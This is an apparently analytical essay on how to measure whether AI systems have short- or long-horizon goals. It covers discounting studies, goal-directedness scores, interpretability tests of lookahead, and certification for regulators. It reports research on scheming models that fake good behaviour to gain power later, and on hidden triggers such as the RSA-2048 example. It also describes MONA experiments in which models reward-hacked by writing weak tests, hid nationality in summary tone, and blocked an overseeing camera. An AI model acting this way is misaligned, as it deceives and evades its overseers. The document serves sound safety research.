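*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, and the hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. Because a hyperbolic curve falls slowly at long delays, the paper concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

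Other studies disagree about how patient models are. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found models more patient than people, using a standard 27-question survey. The models' values of $k$ were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for humans. If the delays are in days, as is usual for this survey, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for a person and after more than 200 for a model.

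These figures assume that a model has a stable discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't respond consistently to longer delays and larger later rewards, so a single indifference point would mean little. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, given a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

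A model's answers may also imitate what it has read about human choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose a payment in one week over 20 cents in four weeks until the earlier payment fell to 16 cents. It described the switch as a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve could also come from such imitation.

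The models in these surveys never receive any money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. The models generally chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The experiment didn't vary delay, but researchers could adapt it by offering a model a choice between one question it likes now and two after ten rounds of tedious work. A model that chose the single question would have to do the same work afterward, because otherwise a dislike of tedium would look like impatience.

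Two benchmarks come closer to testing delay in behaviour. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) and *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapt the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. The model must choose at every step whether to keep waiting, which tests whether it sticks to its choice. However, nobody knows whether the reward is worth anything to the model.

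*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated job search, in which a patient searcher should reject more low offers while waiting for a better one. The models' decisions could be used to calculate discount factors, but were less consistent with any stable preferences than their choices in simple games about sharing money.

There is evidence that survey answers can be a poor guide to choices in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), three open models valued a partner's gains about as much as their own when making one-off choices about sharing money, but gave those gains almost no weight in games with several rounds. The gap persisted in the last round, where discounting and planning no longer matter. The one-off choices involved no delay, so the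 study doesn't show whether answers about patience are equally misleading.

### Two explanations for the same choice

Suppose we watch an agent in the earlier waiting game, where it can take 1 point now or wait ten steps for 3. The agent waits. It could be pursuing the 3 points, or it could care only about the present and get its reward from the act of waiting:

| | Distant goal | Immediate goal |
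|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0 |
| Reward for taking the point | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for starting to wait | 0 | 2.71 |
| Reward after ten steps | 3 | 0 |
| Total value of taking the point | 1 | 1 |
| Total value of waiting | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The two agents agree on the total value of each action, so they make the same choice. If they make mistakes more often when the two values are close, they also make the same mistakes at the same rate.

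We can construct such a pair for any agent. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total value the agent gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Choose any other discount factor $\gamma'$ below 1 and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma' \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

By the Bellman equation, an agent with this reward and the new discount factor arrives at the same $Q$. For example, with a discount factor of 0.8, the agent in the waiting game would need a little over half a point for each step of waiting, plus the 3 points at the end.

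Economists have known about this problem for decades. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) traces it to Rust in 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, who showed that any discount factor can fit the observed choices if the utilities are chosen to suit it. Many economists therefore assume a value, such as 0.95. Researchers often do the same in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when an agent's choices are partly random, observers can recover its rewards, up to a constant, by watching it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But the observers must already know the discount factors, so this result doesn't provide a way to measure them.

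To find the discount factor, we can change later rewards without changing present ones. If we remove the 3 points and tell the agent, an agent with the distant goal should take the immediate point, while one that likes waiting should still wait. Abbring and Daljord prove that, if we exclude values very close to 1, this kind of change narrows the discount factor to a finite set, though not always to a single value. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. A network that relies on a value stored before the change might keep waiting, and we would wrongly conclude that it likes waiting.

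*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) instead uses several experts who share rewards but may have different discount factors. There may be no such group for a single AI system. A fitted horizon can also be too short for purely statistical reasons. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when data are scarce, assuming a shorter horizon can produce rewards that generalise better to new states.

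Developers may not be able to learn a network's goal horizon by looking up the discount factor they used in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that machine-learning researchers often choose this number to keep total rewards finite and make the calculations converge. It affects which behaviour is rewarded in training, but the trained network may generalise differently.

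A model that contributes little to a shared pot may not care about its partner, may discount later benefits, or may not consider them at all. Abels and colleagues tried to separate discounting from limited planning by fitting, for each model, a discount factor and a probability that it considers only the immediate result of its action. Discounting and one-step planning predict the same choices when the discount factor is zero, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Their games also lasted at most five rounds, which makes it hard to distinguish an effective horizon of 100 rounds from one of 1,000. Because they inferred planning from choices alone, an agent that looks one step ahead with an accurate value function would appear to plan to the end of the game.

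### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of asking which goal a system has, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a proposed goal predicts what it does. They consider agents that pursue the goal with varying degrees of success but otherwise act as randomly as possible, and select the one that best predicts the observed behaviour. If $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour of such an agent, with $\beta$ setting how strongly it pursues the goal, the score is

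$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action actually taken in state $s_t$ and $n_t$ is the number of actions available. The second term subtracts the result of guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

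We can introduce a horizon by trying different discount factors, either with the rewards fixed or with the rewards allowed to vary too. Suppose the rewards are fixed and an agent in the waiting game waits 90% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is the better choice and the score is 0.37. With 0.8, waiting is the worse choice, but the score is still 0.37, because the standard version gives the same score to an agent that reliably avoids a goal as to one that reliably pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that makes the score negative for avoidance, which would change the second score to −0.37. If we also let the rewards vary, every discount factor can fit equally well again.

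The other option is to vary the date of the outcome, computing one score for the state of the world tomorrow and another for its state next week. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the agent's present action can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the score for tomorrow must be at least as high as the score for next week. A high score for tomorrow is therefore hard to interpret, because tomorrow's state could be the goal or only a means to it. A high score for next week could also be a side effect of pursuing a goal for tomorrow. A sharp fall from tomorrow's score to next week's is some evidence of a short horizon, provided we chose the right outcomes to measure.

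The score depends heavily on what the proposed goal can be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. A language model would then look highly goal-directed towards the text it writes, whatever goals it had for the text's effects. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a small maze but hard in the real world.

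*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, an agent that measures blocks badly can score 1 without building the tallest possible tower. To study horizon, researchers could reward the same task after different delays. If longer delays lowered the score but didn't change the abilities required, that would suggest the agent cared less about later rewards, unless it doubted that they would come.

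All of these methods infer goals from behaviour. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out, behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent pursues it optimally, observes everything and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, which is a reason to look inside the network as well.

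### Moving a goal inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the deciding junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. So the agent uses an internal representation of the cheese's location to choose its moves. Moving the cheese itself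 redirected the agent more effectively than editing these channels, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

The study also shows how a behavioural delay test could mislead. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close, which looks like discounting. But the delay in a maze is the number of steps along the path, and straight-line distance predicted the agent's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. At least part of the apparent discounting was therefore a response to straight-line distance rather than delay.

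These edits change the goal's location, but a test of goal horizon has to change when the goal arrives. Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer to this with Qwen3-4B, where they found activations that order time horizons from seconds to centuries. Adding a steering vector at layer 22 multiplied the model's odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. When the steering was slightly stronger, the model's text got worse. The experiment shows that researchers can influence this preference, but not that the model was pursuing an outcome at any particular date.

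A stricter test would be to find where an agent represents a reward's arrival time and edit only that. Our agent with a discount factor of 0.933 is indifferent between 1 point now and 2 points after 10 steps. If we change the represented delay to 100 steps, the 2 points should be worth only 0.002 points now, and the agent should take the immediate point. If it did, and kept waiting after random edits of the same size, the internal and behavioural tests would support each other. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might rely on a stored value instead. Such values can also be hard to find, as the failed search for plan values in the DRC showed.

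### Lookahead depth as one piece of evidence

Lookahead depth can still contribute to an estimate of goal horizon if we know how often systems with different horizons would produce the same measurement. Suppose a system either gives no weight to anything after 10 steps (a short horizon) or gives substantial weight to outcomes 100 steps away (a long one), and we consider the two equally likely. We then measure a causal depth of at most 3 steps. The percentages below are invented:

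| | No useful value function | Accurate value function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result with a short horizon | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of this result with a long horizon | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a short horizon | 8 | 1.33 |
| Probability of a short horizon, starting from 50% | 89% | 57% |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 8 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. A shallow result therefore shifts our estimate much less if the system has an accurate value function.

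Finding that a system looks far ahead can also be uninformative, as in the bond trader example. If 90% of systems with either goal horizon would look that far ahead, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the finding doesn't change the probability of either horizon.

Now suppose the system also refuses a very large reward due after 50 steps, and that a refusal is five times as likely with a short horizon. If the two results are independent once we know the horizon, we can multiply their ratios. Without a useful value function, the combined ratio is 40 and the probability of a short horizon is 98%. With an accurate one, the combined ratio is 6.7 and the probability is 87%, only four points more than the delay test gives by itself.

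But the results may not be independent. A system that hasn't learned that the later reward exists won't wait for it and will show no lookahead towards it, whatever its goal horizon. Multiplying the ratios would then count the same failure twice. To replace the invented percentages with real ones, researchers would need to run both tests on many networks whose goal horizons they had already established, for example by changing later rewards and seeing how the networks responded.

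## Whether a lookahead measurement could certify short-horizon goals

Certifying that an AI system has short-horizon goals would mean certifying that it gives no weight to outcomes after some point, such as a week after it starts a task. Such a system would have no reason to behave well this month in order to gain power next year. Researchers can't observe goals directly, so one idea is to certify the system if they search its network for lookahead beyond a week and find none.

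### Who would want one

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether ordinary training could produce systems that fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. Such a system needs goals that extend beyond the *episode*, which he defines as the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If no AI system could seize power for at least six months, a model that cares only about its reward within a shorter episode would have no incentive to help prepare a takeover. It might even report other systems preparing one, if reporting earned it a reward. Carlsmith adds that anyone who relies on such a time limit needs to ensure that it holds.

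Developers can't infer how far ahead a model's goals extend from the length of its training episodes. If training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, the model could learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes or over all time, because both goals might earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected for effects a trillion years away but still produced some people who care about them.

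Regulators might want a certificate too. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is about systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such a system aims to maximise its reward and people might withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their control. Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency, so they propose forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Developers would then want to show that the rule doesn't cover their systems.

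A certificate could also matter to customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says some high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

### The argument for a certificate

To get from "we found no lookahead beyond a week" to "this system has no goals beyond a week", we need five premises:

1. A system can pursue a distant outcome only if it represents that outcome when it chooses an action.
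2. The instruments would detect the representation.
3. The tested inputs cover the situations that matter.
4. The tested network is the whole system.
5. The result still holds after further training and in new settings.

### Does a distant goal have to be represented?

A network can act to get a late reward using a stored value that doesn't represent the reward itself, so the first premise is false as a general rule. It may be closer to the truth for systems that can take on many unfamiliar goals, because a value learned for one goal is of little use for another.

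Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They show how to work out, from the agent's choices alone, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals, and its choices show which goal in each pair is easier to achieve. If an action leads to a certain state with probability $P$, the error in their estimate of $P$ is at most

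$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is 0.75 for two sub-goals, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.07 for 101 sub-goals. An agent that handles long sequences of sub-goals well must therefore have learned a lot about how its environment works. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals due on the next step without its choices revealing any of these probabilities.

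This helps the first premise only a little. The information is in the agent's policy (its choices across all situations and goals), and the network may not use a model of the future in a given forward pass. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has many meanings and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that pursues a single distant goal in a familiar environment, and such a system could rely entirely on stored values.

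### Would the instruments find it?

A null result can leave open the possibility that a model plans ahead. Jacopin found no rhyme plan at the newline in small language models. Besides steering, he checked every feature active at the newline, but he classified these features by the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan stored in another form.

His patching test didn't depend on features, and he reports that it could detect an effect of 1.4%. Any null result offered as evidence for a certificate should come with a figure like this, because otherwise the test may have been too weak to find an effect. But his figure applies only to rhymes and to one position in the text.

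A goal such as "have more influence next year" would be much harder to look for. It has no rhyme or destination square for researchers to use as a label, and they may not know which outcome to test for. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate superintelligent systems. He writes that it seems extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers might have missed it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a complete understanding of models and now prefers work that it can check on measurable tasks.

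An instrument that misses some lookahead can still be useful if we know how much it misses. To measure this, researchers can build networks with known lookahead and count how often the instrument detects it. The share it detects is its *sensitivity*. A sensitivity measured on small artificial networks may not apply to a large language model, but it at least gives a numerical estimate of how likely the instrument is to miss a plan.

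### What 300 clean tests can show

Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which a network looks beyond the limit, and $s$ the instrument's sensitivity. If the tests are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance of detecting nothing in $n$ tests is $(1-sp)^n$. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

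| Independent tests with no detection | Sensitivity | Upper limit on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.2% |

With an upper bound of 2% on the share of decisions that look past the horizon limit, a system that makes a million decisions a day could still look past it in 20,000 of them. If the test detects half of such decisions, researchers would need about six million tests with no detections to lower the bound to one in a million.

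The tests also have to be independent. If someone writes 30 tasks and produces ten versions of each by changing the names, the network may treat all ten alike. The 300 results would then provide about as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the limit would be closer to 10% than to 1%.

Sensitivity is an estimate too. If an instrument finds lookahead in 10 of 20 artificial networks, its true sensitivity could be as low as 30%. At that sensitivity, 300 clean tests give a limit of 3.3%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

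All these limits apply only to inputs like those sampled. Carlsmith repeats an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. People seem very far from factoring a number that large, so no test could include that input. More ordinarily, a system might make long-term plans only when it has a real opportunity to escape control. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) asks how anyone could test for this without giving the system such an opportunity.

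Measuring activations offers a partial answer. Researchers can show the network an invented opportunity, record its activations and discard its output before it can take effect. This is safer than a behavioural test in the real world, but if the network can distinguish the invented opportunity from a real one, the activations may show only how it responds to a test.

### The rest of the system and later versions

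A network that looks only a few tokens ahead can follow a much longer plan if it writes the plan down or stores it in memory. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) makes the related argument that limits on training computation are a poor guide to the risk from agents whose abilities come mainly from computation at run time, and that regulators should look at how far the agents operate autonomously.

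One could repair the fourth premise by measuring the network and also inspecting the agent's notes and written reasoning. Text is easier to check than activations, at least while people can understand it and the agent follows it. But the certificate would then depend on two kinds of evidence, and it would miss a long-term plan that neither covers.

A different problem is that a model's goals may change with further training. According to Carlsmith, a model may start with a tangle of habits and impulses, then reflect on them and settle on a goal with no time limit. He is not convinced that this will happen, since many people never organise their goals this way. He also questions whether gradient descent, the usual training method, can easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, because it makes tiny adjustments that each have to improve the reward. He argues by analogy that no tiny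 change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future.

This gives some reason to expect goals to survive a small update, but it isn't a measurement. An update could also let lookahead determine the output in cases where other preferences had overridden it, as they did in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Results for one model don't carry over to a larger one, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability increased with size. The simplest solution is to certify one fixed version and test again after every update.

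A new setting can lengthen the time horizon of a model's goals without any retraining. Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in clicks, tokens or simulated steps instead of hours. Suppose an assistant learns in training to care only about what happens within its next 100 clicks, which usually takes a few minutes. If it later has to wait a day for a reply after each click, the same 100 clicks take more than three months. A certificate that states a limit in days would also have to specify how long each step takes.

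### Why a positive result shows more than a null result

Suppose a developer claims that a network never uses information about anything more than five steps ahead. Researchers could refute this by finding one input where editing the network's representation of the eighth step changes its present choice as predicted. To prove the claim, they would have to rule out such an effect on every input and for every way the network might store the information.

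A positive result has to be sound, unlike the supposed finding of a plan in the Python task about tetrahedral numbers. It would be sensible to have a second team repeat it on new inputs, with random edits as a control.

Even a sound positive result doesn't show that the system has long-term goals, as the example of the bond trader made clear.

| Result | "It never looks more than five steps ahead" | "It has no goals beyond five steps" |
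|---|---|---|
| Sound causal effect at eight steps | Refuted | Undecided, because a short-term goal may require long forecasts |
| No effect found | Supported for the sampled inputs, within the sampling limit | Undecided, because the system may rely on stored values |

For a regulator, lookahead measurements are therefore more useful for flagging a system than for clearing it. A large causal depth could contradict a developer's claim that its product doesn't plan ahead, and justify closer inspection. That alone would not be enough to apply the rule proposed by Cohen and colleagues, which also depends on how capable the planner is. A null result should not exempt a system from that rule either. Nanda recommends treating interpretability as one of several defences, and this seems the right role for lookahead measurements too.

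Some behavioural evidence can support a short horizon more directly. Carlsmith imagines a model that has learned to follow its curiosity within the episode, even when this means being harmful or dishonest. Given a chance to do so, the model should take it even if it knows that researchers will penalise and retrain it afterwards, because it doesn't care about anything after the episode. A model with longer-term goals has a reason to refuse. Misbehaving in this test is therefore some evidence of a short horizon, but a model with long-term goals might also misbehave if it doesn't think strategically about retraining. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may be harmless or may be waiting for a later opportunity.

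### Training a system to have a short horizon

Instead of searching a finished network for long-term goals, developers could try to avoid creating them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method for this kind of purpose. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards now and later. MONA instead favours the action $a$ that maximises

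$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only steps that the overseer considers useful.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers would not want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received a reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Its reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

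In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality.

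The third experiment used a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, while a camera watched and ended the game. Agents trained over a longer horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but the MONA agent didn't.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it may stop an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, but saw it as preparation for much more capable ones.

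MONA restricts what training rewards, which is different from restricting the model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives a MONA agent no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the trained model will avoid multi-step reward hacking. Language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and a model could have acquired long-term tendencies before MONA training began.

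The approval reward might even encourage a long-term goal. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model for actions that look likely to increase long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the model might get the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit, even though each reward arrives immediately. The same could happen with a good overseer in MONA.

Carlsmith also describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which a short-sighted training algorithm sometimes produced agents that gave up reward to benefit later ones. Each day, an agent could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The algorithm, a form of Q-learning, ignored rewards on later days, so we would expect the agent to take the point, but some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that the algorithm estimates an action's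 value from the average reward that has followed it. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the previous day, so the algorithm assigns a high value to giving. Agents trained with simpler policy-gradient methods learned to take the point.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether their agents cheated but did not measure how far ahead the agents' goals reached. A useful next experiment would be to train copies of the same model with and without MONA, then offer both the same delayed rewards in unfamiliar tasks. If the MONA copies were less willing to wait but just as capable, this would suggest MONA had shortened the horizon of their goals.

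Another option is to design a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that only forms hypotheses and estimates the probabilities of answers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever the system's model of the world was wrong. Someone would still have to verify that the finished system had no goals.

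### A certificate that present methods could support

A more defensible certificate would describe the lookahead that researchers tested for and the training that developers used. It would make no claim about the system's goals. The entries below are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed version of the network, in a single forward pass, without notes or memory |
| Inputs | 300 independent tasks, chosen at random from last month's use |
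| Test | Edits to represented actions 10 to 50 steps ahead, with random edits for comparison |
| Sensitivity | Found lookahead in 10 of 20 networks built to have it |
| Result | No detections, so lookahead of this kind occurs on at most 3.3% of such inputs, with at least 90% confidence |
| Training | No reward depended on anything that happened more than one hour after an action |
| Expiry | Any further training, new type of task or added memory |

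The entry about training is useful because developers can check it from their own records. A training run that lasts from January to July can't have directly rewarded effects more than six months after the action that caused them, and most runs use much shorter periods. But developers would have to include every stage of selection. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. Even if each game counts as a separate episode, this selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to win the last.

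The lookahead entries would be easiest to fill in for a network that plays a game like Sokoban, where researchers can define future actions and edit them. For language models, causal tests have so far covered upcoming words, rhymes and short pieces of code. Nobody has shown that such a test can detect a plan for next week, or measured how sensitive it would be to one. A regulator certifying a language model today could ask for the training entry and for behavioural tests with delayed rewards, but would have to leave the lookahead entries blank for anything beyond the next few lines of text.
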